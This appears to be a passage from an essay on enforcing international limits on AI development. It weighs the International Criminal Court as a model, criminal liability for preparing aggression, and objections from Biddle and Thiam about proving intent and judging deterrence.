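The International Criminal Court could be a model for enforcement even if it never tried a case over a state AI programme. Pearce, in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, recommends studying it as the leading example of a court that enforces international obligations on individuals. He thinks an AI treaty could borrow its rule that national courts get the first chance to prosecute, and its detailed duties for states to cooperate, since the developers, companies and data centres might all be in different countries. He worries about a company that develops AI illegally in one country and profits from it in another.

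Pearce is mainly thinking of private developers, and he notes that regulation would probably target companies, which the Court cannot try. A state AI programme better fits the Court's model of trying individuals, since someone in government must have approved it. But national courts would be much less useful, because they would have to try their own country's leaders for carrying out official policy. Pearce considers states unlikely to agree to put dangerous AI development under an international criminal court. He still thinks a treaty should include some penalty, perhaps like the fines in the European Union's AI Act.

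Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which Pearce mentions, consists of general principles, does not limit AI training and does not cover national defence.

### Objections and replies

Francis Biddle, one of the Nuremberg judges, later wanted to remove "preparation" from the definition of the crime. "Doesn't every country plan for aggressive action in case of war", he asked in a passage that Thiam quotes. The 1954 draft met this objection by excluding preparation for self-defence, but prosecutors would still have to prove what the preparation was for. German prosecutors dismissed every complaint about ordinary defence policy, which suggests that they can tell it from aggression. The dismissals may also show that the offence is too hard to prove to be of any use. Biddle's objection is much weaker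 against a law that enforces an agreed limit, because breaking arms treaties, unlike planning for war, is not something every country does.

Intentions are also difficult to prove before an attack. The Nuremberg prosecutors had documents that the Allies captured after defeating Germany, but a government still preparing an attack controls its own files. Supporters of a crime of preparation can reply that plans sometimes leak, and that treaty inspections would produce evidence without anyone's cooperation. However, evidence from inspections would show that a government broke the treaty's limit but not why, so it would support a conviction for the breach and little else.

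The most serious objection is that prosecutors would have to judge other countries' deterrence. A prosecutor might have to decide whether an AI-designed missile shield was meant to protect a country or to let it strike first without fear of retaliation. Governments disagree about such questions, and the International Court of Justice declined to rule on the policy of deterrence in 1996. *National Legislation on Individual Responsibility for Conduct Amounting to Aggression* (Reisinger Coracini, 2010) reports that the International Law Commission considered aggression "inherently unsuitable for trial by national courts". Thiam feared that acting on suspicion would invite abuse and honest mistakes, and thought that preventing wars was a job for the Security Council.

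His alternative would not help if the state preparing the attack had a veto there. A treaty limit would work better, because governments would decide in advance what was too dangerous, and a prosecutor would only have to show that someone had exceeded the limit. But the governments with the strongest AI programmes would have to accept a limit that exposed their own leaders to prosecution.
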